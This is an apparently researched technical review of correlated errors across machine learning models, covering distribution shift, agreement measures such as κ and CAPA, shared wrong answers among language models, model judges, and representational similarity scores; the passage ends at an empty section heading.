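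Copies with higher ordinary accuracy did not rely much more on the stereotypes, which suggests that the tasks do not require them. Developers could therefore probably select or train a copy that relies less on stereotypes without losing accuracy.

These language experiments used models with at most 340 million weights, far fewer than current language models have. The differences may be larger or smaller in newer models.

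### When accuracy stays predictable

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found much more regular behaviour. They trained about 3,000 models, including neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by the most similar training images. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary data. On many datasets, the points fell almost exactly on one straight line after they stretched both axes near 0% and 100%.

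The table shows how much of the variation in shifted accuracy the line accounts for (R²).

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new set collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
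| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Later images from the worst-performing region | 162 | 0.984 |

Most models were less accurate on the shifted data, but their ordinary accuracy predicted the size of the drop. Larger models, longer training and more training data from the same source changed both accuracies but kept a model on the line relating them. For shifts like these, a developer can find the best model for the shifted data by choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy.

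This result and that of D'Amour and colleagues can both hold because the two studies compare different models. Miller's models range from very weak to very strong, so a line can account for nearly all the variation even if copies of one model differ somewhat. If accuracies on the shifted data have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the typical deviation from the line is nearly 4 points at an R² of 0.94 and about 1 point at an R² of 0.996. Each of Miller's points is a single trained model, not an average over seeds, so larger differences between seeds would have been visible as scatter.

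The ObjectNet results fit both accounts. BiT is 26 points more accurate than ResNet-50, while the standard deviation across copies of either network is at most half a point. The differences between seeds may be real, but they are much too small to affect the overall trend. On HANS, by contrast, copies with nearly the same ordinary accuracy differed by as much as 50 points.

Miller and colleagues call the evidence for underspecification in computer vision "nuanced". They agree that some distortions produce large differences between models that are equally accurate on ordinary images, and they accept the result for retinal photographs. They consider the result for skin types less clear, partly because D'Amour and colleagues did not correct for running several tests.

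### When the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues also found datasets without a clear linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data. The clearest case is Camelyon17, in which a model decides whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. The training patches come from three hospitals and the shifted ones from a fourth, where staining and imaging differ. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. This variation remained when the researchers averaged ten runs of each model, so random seeds did not fully explain it. Training on heavily altered images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

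Part of the reason may be that the test patches are so alike. The 85,054 patches in the shifted test set come from only ten slides. If a model has trouble with the staining on one slide, it may misclassify thousands of patches together. In a simulation with CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues replaced the test images with many altered versions of a few originals, and shifted accuracy became more variable.

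Another exception is random noise added to CIFAR-10 images, where the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. To explain this, Miller and colleagues analysed a simple case with two classes, each a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The clouds are the same size and equally wide in every direction, and a model separates them with a flat boundary. A distribution shift moves the clouds in a random direction and brings them closer together or widens them.

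In a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to any boundary, so moving the clouds in that direction hardly affects which side the points are on. Accuracy changes almost entirely because of the change in distance and width. This affects all models in the same way, and their accuracies before and after the change fall on a line. With the settings in one of the paper's simulations, for example, 95% accuracy becomes about 88% and 80% becomes about 72%, whichever boundary the model uses.

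The line disappears if the shift is not random with respect to the models. D'Amour and colleagues showed this with a simple neural network whose first layer has random weights. Two such networks with different weights had the same ordinary error, but a small shift chosen to harm one of them tripled its error and barely affected the other's. Results on HANS may vary so much for a similar reason, because its designers chose sentences on which a particular shortcut fails. A new set of ordinary photographs does not target any particular cue.

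In this theory, the line also breaks down if the clouds are wider in some directions than in others and the shift adds equal noise in all directions. A model can gain ordinary accuracy by relying on the narrow directions, where the classes overlap least, but noise does the most damage there, so a model with higher ordinary accuracy can have lower shifted accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 by giving the added noise the same pattern of variation as the images. The line then accounted for 93% of the variation in shifted accuracy instead of 44%.

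Training data from a third source sometimes moves models off the line. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife images. On the satellite images, networks with and without ImageNet training followed the same line. Miller and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet may enable a network to recognise objects from different angles. That would help with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

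### Smaller differences in WILDS

Camelyon17, the satellite images and the wildlife photographs belong to WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. In *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained at least three copies of a model for each dataset. They found little evidence that performance varies more between copies on shifted data than on ordinary data. With two datasets excluded, the standard deviation averaged 2.6% on shifted data and 2.0% on ordinary data.

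The standard deviations in the paper's own table are even closer, averaging about 2.2 points on shifted data and 2.1 on ordinary data if one dataset's correlation is treated as a percentage. Two datasets account for most of both averages. Camelyon17 has 6.4 points on shifted data and 5.2 on ordinary data, and a dataset that uses satellite images to estimate wealth has 6 on both. The other six average about 0.9 on both. But three or so copies are too few to measure a standard deviation well, and they could easily miss a rare copy that behaves very differently.

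The omitted datasets are product reviews and online comments. On the comments, where a model has to detect abuse, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 points overall but 3.6 points for the demographic group with the lowest accuracy. Koh and colleagues left these datasets out because accuracy naturally varies more on a small group, but group size probably does not explain all of the difference. If a copy's errors on different comments are independent, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of 3.6 points only in a group of fewer than about 200 comments. The group is probably larger than that, since the whole dataset has 448,000 comments.

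The design of WILDS may also have reduced the differences. Each dataset includes training data from several sources, such as different hospitals, which makes cues that work in only one source less useful to the model. Koh and colleagues also used a separate set of shifted data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. This gave them a criterion beyond in-distribution accuracy, which an underspecified pipeline needs.

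### Equal accuracy on shifted data

Most of this evidence consists of accuracies, so it only partly answers whether retrained models behave differently. Models with different accuracies on shifted data must behave differently, but models with equal accuracies may still get different examples right, just as they may on ordinary test data. For example, two copies of BERT that each get 28% of the word-overlap pairs right, the average on HANS, could have a κ anywhere from −0.39 to 1. One copy might get pairs with swapped subjects right, and the other pairs with relative clauses.

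The same applies to two models at the same point on one of Miller's lines. The variation in accuracy between seeds is therefore only a minimum estimate of how much the models' behaviour differs.

Error overlap may still help to explain the lines. Miller and colleagues mention a condition that Mania and Sra proposed in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*: if how often models of different accuracy make shared and separate errors stays about the same when the data change, their accuracies will lie close to a line. Testing this on HANS or Camelyon17 would require each model's answer to each input.

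### Training models to differ

Retraining with new seeds finds only some of the solutions that fit the training data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) points out that ordinary training tends to find the simplest cue, so even a large group of copies may all rely on it. If every copy fails a stress test, as on HANS's passive sentences, the failure might therefore still be due to underspecification, because other solutions that ordinary training rarely reaches may fit the training data equally well.

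Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, searches for such solutions directly. It trains one network with several final layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Every head has to label the training data correctly. Training also pushes the heads to give unrelated answers on unlabelled inputs from the new source.

DivDis trains the heads to give unrelated answers, rather than opposite ones, by reducing the mutual information between their answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Two opposite heads have the maximum mutual information. For example, a head that labeled every cow a camel and every camel a cow would always disagree with a correct head but would rely on exactly the same features. A head that uses the animal and one that uses the background have no mutual information if cows and camels appear equally often on grass and on sand. An additional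 term discourages a head from giving every new input the same label.

In a simple test, the training points lay only in the upper-left and lower-right quarters of a plane, so many different straight lines could separate the two classes. With 20 heads, DivDis found lines that covered the whole range of possible solutions.

The developer then needs more information to choose a head. DivDis asks a person to label a few of the new inputs on which the heads disagree most, usually 16. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right on each input where they disagree, so each label shows which head is right. If the better head is right on 80% of these inputs, 16 labels will identify it about 99% of the time.

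Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on data in which a model could classify every training example correctly by relying on a misleading cue. With four labels from the new source, DivDis did better than two methods that fine-tuned a model on 128 labels. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with altered backgrounds, it improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by more than 15% when the researchers tuned its settings without information about the backgrounds.

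The method needs unlabelled data from the new source, which a developer may not have before deploying a model. It also cannot find different solutions if only one fits the training data well.

Choosing one model can work better than combining several, although ensembles often benefit from models that make different errors. In the cows and camels example, averaging the shape model and the background model would give about 72.5% accuracy at the zoo, because they would cancel each other out whenever the cues conflict. The shape model alone would score 95%. D'Amour and colleagues make the more general point that averaging equally accurate models may be worse than carefully selecting one when some of them are known to do badly on new data.

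## Language models that give the same wrong answers

κ does not depend on which wrong answer a model gives. Researchers can examine the answers of language models more closely, because many tests for these models are multiple-choice exams with at most ten options. When two models both fail on a question, do they choose the same wrong option?

The same-wrong-answer rate is the share of matching answers among the questions that both models get wrong. If models chose at random among the wrong options, the rate would be 1/(k − 1) on questions with k options, which is one third for four options and one ninth for ten.

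### Hundreds of models on the same exams

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) calculates this rate for models on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available models, runs one, and researchers at Stanford run the other, HELM. Both use exam questions on many subjects.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Options | Same-wrong-answer rate | Random choice |
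|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 3 to 10 | 0.423 | 0.127 |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.333 |

On questions that both models got wrong, every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM gave the same answer more often than random choice would predict. Some pairs almost always agreed, such as Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which gave the same answer to 99.87% of these questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. If such models have a common origin, the leaderboard has fewer independent models than it lists.

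*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, the exam behind the Hugging Face figures. It also found that every pair gave the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, but the excess seems to have been much smaller. The median number of questions that both models in a pair missed was about 4,600, and the median result was 13 standard deviations above chance. A pair with both of these values would match only about 6 percentage points more often than under random choice, compared with 30 points in the Hugging Face data. It is unclear why the results differ so much on the same exam.

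Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, in 1,800 combinations. There was no answer key, so the researchers rated 450 combinations themselves and measured how far each model deviated from the human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because any error in a human rating affects both models' deviations. If the human and model ratings had equal, independent noise, the deviations would still have a correlation of 0.5.

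*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. A forecasting error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. The human range also comes from earlier research rather than from people answering the same questions.

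### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find out which models agree most. It estimates how much each characteristic of a pair changes the outcome when the others stay the same. The next table gives the estimated changes in the same-wrong-answer rate or, for the résumés, in the correlation of deviations. The last two rows combine the separate estimates for the two models' accuracies.

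| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not available | not available |
| Both accuracies one standard deviation above average | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |
| Both accuracies one standard deviation below average | −0.004 | −0.083 | 0.000 |

Being made by the same company has a clear effect on both leaderboards, but for the résumés the effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Models of similar size also agreed more. These effects are unsurprising, since related models share data and training methods. The effect of accuracy is more surprising because it remains after the regression accounts for the other characteristics. On HELM, the estimated agreement rate is 0.74 for two strong models and 0.52 for two weak ones, even if different companies made them.

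### A measure that includes probabilities

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended κ to account for which answer each model gives and how confident it is. They call the measure Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA).

For each question, the calculation multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, then adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions.

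The expected agreement depends on a₁ and a₂, the average probabilities that the two models assign to the right option. It assumes that each model spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. With k options per question,

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

CAPA then has the same form as κ:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the probabilities are unavailable, CAPA assigns a probability of 1 to the option each model chose. With only two options, CAPA then equals κ, because two models that are both wrong must have chosen the same option.

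The worked example for κ can be adapted to 160 four-option questions. Models A and B are both right on 100 and both wrong on 20, and only one is right on the other 40. The expected agreement is 0.5625 + 0.0625/3, or about 0.583.

| Matching answers among the 20 shared errors | Observed agreement | CAPA | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| One third, as with random choice | 0.667 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
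| All | 0.750 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

CAPA is above 0 even when the models never choose the same wrong option, because they are right on the same questions more often than chance predicts. A high CAPA can therefore come from shared correct answers as well as from matching errors.

CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. Suppose two identical copies of a model assign 70% probability to the right option and 30% to one particular wrong option on every four-option question. Their observed agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 and their expected agreement is 0.52, so CAPA is only 0.13. If the copies put all their probability on one option each time and were right on 70% of the questions, CAPA would be 1.

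Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models had higher CAPA values on both MMLU-Pro and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The trend was stronger for models with further training to follow instructions. Greater confidence could explain some of this, but Goel and colleagues report similar trends with other measures of similarity.

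### Attractive wrong options

Random choice is a weak baseline because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Exam writers often include one that reflects a common mistake. Suppose that a share t of wrong answers go to the most tempting option and the rest are spread evenly over the other k − 2 wrong options. Two models that choose independently will then match at a rate of

t² + (1 − t)²/(k − 2).

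A t of about 0.75 gives the HELM rate of 0.60 with four options, and a t of about 0.64 gives the Hugging Face rate of 0.423 with ten. The observed rates could therefore arise even if the models shared only a preference for the same tempting option. A mix of easy and hard images similarly raises κ between image networks.

Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading questions, each with three possible answers, but withheld the passage the questions were about. The model answered each question 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the nine, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Because the order changed, a preference for a position in the list cannot explain this. The model often had strong preferences even when it saw only the answers.

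Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and that some questions are harder, and leave a measure that accounts for this to future work. CAPA's formula also assumes an even spread of wrong answers across the incorrect options. Goel and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, but an easy question can still have one very tempting wrong option.

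Shuffling answers across questions gives another possible baseline. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 1,500 four-option questions about pictures. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after shuffling. Shuffling preserves each model's general preference for certain letters, so letter preferences cannot account for the original rate. It also breaks the link between an answer and its question's options, so the test cannot show whether models agreed because the same wrong options tempted them or for other reasons.

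### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys create false shared errors, just as wrong labels do on ImageNet. They could even produce the relationship between accuracy and agreement. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, 30 of which have a wrong key, and all models give the true answer to those 30. Suppose also that when any two models both get a question truly wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 40% of the time.

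| | Two weak models | Two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors according to the key | 300 | 60 |
| Errors caused by the wrong key, all matching | 30 | 30 |
| Real shared errors that match | 108 | 12 |
| Same-wrong-answer rate | 46% | 70% |

The strong models appear to agree on errors much more than the weak models do only because half of the strong models' supposed errors are correct answers. In practice, weak models would probably miss some of the 30 true answers, which would widen the apparent difference.

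Bradley found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option and the answer key marked it wrong. Six of them had a wrong key or more than one correct option. Weaker agreement is a much less reliable sign of a bad key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. An automated checker found the key wrong on 238 of 998 such questions and right on 653. Most of the others were uncertain.

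Seven questions are far too few to explain the rates of shared errors on an exam with 12,000, and most shared errors are probably real. But wrong keys matter more as models improve, because real errors become rarer. Wrong keys can also spread, because later tests reuse old questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from MMLU-Pro's key in other benchmarks. The main analyses of Kim and Goel do not remove questions with wrong keys, so they don't show how much of the accuracy trend is real.

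### Comparing each pair with other models

A better baseline would use the answers that other models give to the same question. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, built one from 38 models, which each answered questions from ten benchmarks five times. For every pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question matched. This baseline is higher when a question has a tempting wrong option, or when its answer key is wrong and most models give the true answer.

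The average excess was still between about 0.09 and 0.17, depending on the group of pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. However, the correction does not fully account for difficulty, because it assumes that the two models' errors are independent given each model's overall error rate. If half the questions are easy for every model and each model misses 60% of the others, two models that give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss will have an excess of 0.17, even if they have nothing else in common. So the average excess does not show that language models share mistaken beliefs beyond what hard questions and tempting options would produce.

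Tieman and Markou also had the models write answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how similar two models' texts were with a compression program, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. After a correction for how often each character occurred, the most similar pairs had an excess similarity of 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. The relationship between text similarity and shared errors held on all ten benchmarks after they accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Some pairs therefore share more errors than others because of the models themselves.

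In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for blocks of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they might if a whole block required the same knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotated order of the options, the remaining pattern was barely significant and seemed to come from two pairs of near-duplicate models and the same small model. This is some evidence against large shared gaps in knowledge, though the study examined which questions models miss rather than which wrong option they choose.

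### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another because human grading is slow and expensive. Errors that the two models share distort the grades. In one analysis, Kim and colleagues used a judge model's own answers as the answer key. The judge then marks a wrong answer as right if it made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong if its own answer is wrong.

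The size of the distortion follows from three quantities. Let w be the share of questions that both models get wrong, s their same-wrong-answer rate, and m the share that only the graded model gets right. The grade will differ from the true accuracy by

sw − m.

For example, a judge with 90% accuracy might grade models against its own answers and give the same wrong answer as a model on 60% of the questions they both get wrong (s = 0.6). If a model with 60% accuracy is wrong together with the judge on 8% of all questions and right on the other 2% that the judge gets wrong, its grade will be 2.8 points too high. For a model with 95% accuracy, those shares might be 3% and 7%, which would make its grade 5.2 points too low. The two grades would then differ by 27 points, although the models' accuracies differ by 35. In the HELM data, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate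 than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues ran a more realistic test of judges. Nine judge models, working without an answer key, marked written answers from up to 39 other models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

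Across all judges, the share of answers approved had an average correlation of 0.84 with CAPA. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge. After accounting for accuracy, the correlation was still substantial, between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. Errors in the answer key may explain some of the remaining correlation, since a judge that approves a correct answer will seem biased if it counts as wrong under the key.

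### Models that learn from other models

Differences between models can be useful when one learns from another. In weak-to-strong training, a large model learns from the answers of a smaller one already trained on the task. Goel and colleagues did this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large model before training | 75.1% |
| Small model that supplies the answers | 79.2% |
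| Large model after training on those answers | 82.5% |
| Large model trained on the correct answers instead | 86.3% |

The large model became more accurate than its teacher. It gained more on tasks where the two models had been less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity (CAPA) and gain. The correlation fell to −0.35 when the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy between the models, so that difference seems to explain most of the relationship.

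Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the small model got right and the large model got wrong even after training on correct answers. The large model trained by the small one got 42.2% of them right. They conclude that it must have picked up knowledge that only the small model had. Chance may explain part of this figure, since a second large model trained on the correct answers with a new random seed would probably also get some of these questions right.

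### Voting on Colombian law

Matching errors are particularly harmful when models vote, because they can outvote a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

This number probably overstates the agreement if it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning, uses a similar measure and gives 0.33 as the value when answers are spread evenly over three wrong options. But the measure is always 1 when only one model fails and at least 0.5 when two do, and many of the Colombian questions may have had only a few failing models.

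Manrique and colleagues conclude from the next table that majority voting does not help and that better individual models are needed.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 right | 98.4% |

The vote was almost 10 points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15. It lost to the best model partly because every model had an equal vote, including two with accuracies below 60%. Shared errors also lowered the vote's accuracy. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and failed independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

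The 98.4% in the last row provides almost no evidence about what the models know. Manrique and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the models collectively know almost every answer, but with four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would choose the right answer 98.7% of the time.

The same data also provide the clearest recent example of models failing on different questions. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on only 5. On the other 205 (67%), some were right and others were wrong. Differences in skill probably explain much of this variation, because accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair, because they depended on documents that the models had not received or on recent court rulings, and one had an option with contradictory numbers. A κ between each pair of the four most accurate models would show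 whether leading models fail on different questions, but the paper reports only how often models chose the same option, which has to be high for accurate models whatever errors they make.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a different model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so this figure measures agreement between the models more than error. In a further simulation, firms hired the best applicants when they used the newest models, which were more accurate but also more alike, so accuracy mattered more than diversity, as it did in the vote on Colombian law.

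### People and models in everyday reasoning

In the image experiments, networks made different errors from people. Language models might make errors more like people's, since they learn from text people wrote. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 142 people with 46 models on short questions about everyday events, each with two possible answers. In one, a dish is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the dish gets warmer or colder. When the dish was coffee, 79% of people correctly chose "colder", but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

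People averaged 71% correct. A second group of 70 people saw some of their missed questions again, and an error the first time made another error almost four times as likely, which suggests that the errors were not just lapses of attention.

The questions fell into 22 groups by subject and format. The model that best matched people, gemma-4-12b, tended to do worse on the same groups as people, with a correlation of 0.89 between its preference for the right answer and human accuracy. This comparison uses averages, so it meets only the lower standard that Green called "molar". The match was weaker on single questions, with a correlation of 0.40 when the questions differed only in an irrelevant object, as with coffee and stew.

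Studdiford and Lupyan also compared gemma-4-12b with individual participants. In 15 of the 22 groups, the model matched the participants about as well as they matched one another. This is much closer to human performance than most image networks have come, although the comparison somewhat favours gemma-4-12b because it was the best match out of 46 models. The study does not report κ, so its results cannot be compared directly with the image results.

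The researchers then tried to find the cause by switching off attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. Some heads responded mainly to the particular objects in a question and others to the abstract relations between them. Switching off the object heads reduced the match with people more than switching off the relation heads did. It also reduced accuracy more, so general damage to the model may explain part of the effect.

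More accurate models tended to match human answers less well. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 90% of the questions and GPT-5.2 on 87%, but both matched them less well than gemma-4-12b, which was right on 61%. Studdiford and Lupyan attribute this to the stronger models avoiding mistakes that people often make. The high agreement between people and models in this study therefore applies mainly to models that are no better than people at the task.

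## What representational similarity scores miss

Error consistency, measured by κ, compares the answers two networks give. A representational similarity score compares the activations of their neurons on the same inputs and summarizes the comparison as a single number. This number can't reliably predict which inputs the networks get wrong, so researchers still need to measure κ. Two networks can have nearly identical activations and share no more errors than chance would produce. It is also possible for networks to give exactly the same answers when their activations are very different.

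### Two common scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. A researcher shows two networks the same inputs, records the activations of one layer in each, and then measures how much each network's activations differ between every pair of inputs. The RSA score is the correlation between the two networks' lists of differences. It is high when inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. The two layers can have different numbers of neurons, because RSA does not match individual neurons between them.

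Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) in 2019. Let A be a table of the first layer's activations, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input, after subtracting each neuron's average. Let B be the same table for the second layer. Then

CKA = ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ × ‖BBᵀ‖),

where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns exchanged, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Each entry of ABᵀ measures how strongly one neuron in the first layer varies together with one neuron in the second. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. It stays the same if one rotates a layer's activations or multiplies them all by the same number.

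### An example with matched accuracy

Suppose two networks sort photographs into two equally common classes, and each has a layer of two neurons. In both networks, one neuron carries a strong signal, 10u, where u has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the class. For example, u might be the photograph's brightness. The other neuron carries a small feature, v in the first network and w in the second. Each feature is either 1 or −1 and indicates the right class 80% of the time, and the two features' errors are independent. Each network classifies each photograph using its own small feature.

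Both networks are therefore 80% accurate, and κ is 0. To calculate CKA, divide each product of tables by the number of photographs. AAᵀ and BBᵀ then have 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. ABᵀ has 100 and 0.36, because v and w are equal on 68% of photographs and opposite on 32%. The result is

CKA = (100² + 0.36²) / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999.

RSA is also above 0.9999 if u follows a normal distribution and the researcher uses squared distances.

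CKA is so high because it squares the variances, which gives strong signals even more weight. The next table repeats the calculation for weaker shared signals.

| Shared signal | Its share of each layer's variance | CKA | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1u | 50% | 0.56 | 0 |
| 2u | 80% | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3u | 90% | 0.99 | 0 |
| 10u | 99% | 0.9999 | 0 |

Two networks can also give identical answers when their CKA is close to zero. Suppose both classify photographs by v, but the first also carries 10u and the second 10t, where t is unrelated to u. CKA is then 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, although the networks give the same answer to every photograph and κ is 1.

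Two layers can have a low CKA even if they carry the same features. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating neurons can bring the score arbitrarily close to 0. Suppose two layers carry the same two independent features. In the first layer, 100 neurons carry one feature and a single neuron carries the other, and in the second layer the numbers are reversed. Their CKA is 0.02, although a final layer could compute the same answers from either.

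In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied simple networks that multiply the input by one table of weights to get the hidden activations, then by a second table to get the output. They proved that any reversible change to the first table leaves the output unchanged if the second table undoes it. For example, a hidden neuron's activation can be doubled if its outgoing weights are halved. The hidden activations can therefore take almost any form, and Braun and colleagues arranged them in the shape of an elephant without affecting the network's answers. The same activations can also produce different answers if the second table changes.

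A network that solves the task with the smallest possible weights is an important exception, because the training data fully determine how similar its hidden activations are for any two inputs. Braun and colleagues found that networks need task-specific representations for their answers to withstand random changes to the weights, but not for their answers to withstand noise in the inputs or be accurate on new data. Two real networks may therefore have similar activations because both have small weights or withstand changes to their weights, and not only because they compute the same thing.

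### Tests against accuracy

These examples show what is possible but not how often it happens. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested on real networks whether the scores respond to changes that affect performance.

They deleted principal components, which are directions of variation in the activations, from the last layer of BERT, starting with the weakest. After each deletion they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses only this layer, to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They counted a change in a score as detectable if it exceeded the difference between two copies of BERT with different seeds. CKA did not change detectably until they had deleted 97% of the components. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The weak components contained much of the useful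 information, as v and w do in the worked example.

Canonical correlation analysis has the opposite weakness. It finds matching directions in two layers and gives strong and weak directions equal weight. In the worked example, its average correlation would be 0.68, so it would detect the difference between v and w. But random training noise also affects the weak directions. Ding and colleagues tested PWCCA, a weighted version, on copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. PWCCA gave a greater distance between the seventh layers of two copies than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy.

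A third score, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It detected the deletions later than PWCCA but earlier than CKA.

Ding and colleagues then compared many networks with a reference network, usually the most accurate one. For each similarity score, the table shows the rank correlation between the networks' distances from the reference and their differences from it in accuracy.

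| What varied | Measure of accuracy | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's layer and pretraining seed | Probe for positive and negative sentences | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | The same probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS pairs with overlapping words | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
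| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Seed of an image network | Distorted CIFAR-10 images | 0.04 | 0.06 | not available |

The scores do well when the networks' layers differ greatly, but much less well when only the seeds differ, which is the usual case for networks of matched accuracy. The HANS result, which uses the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained, is the most encouraging. The activations came from ordinary MNLI sentences, so the scores contained some information about a weakness that ordinary accuracy did not reveal. Ding and colleagues suggest that the results for antonyms and numbers were worse partly because accuracy varied less on those tests.

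These correlations don't test whether the scores predict shared errors, because they use only the difference in accuracy. Two networks that are both 80% accurate count as behaving identically, whether κ is 0 or 1. *ReSi* (2024), a larger benchmark by Max Klabunde and colleagues, also correlates similarity scores with differences in accuracy in one test. Other tests in the benchmark group networks by how they were trained and assume that networks in the same group should score as more similar than networks in different groups. These tests show whether a score detects a known difference in training, which may or may not affect the networks' errors.

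### Tests against individual answers

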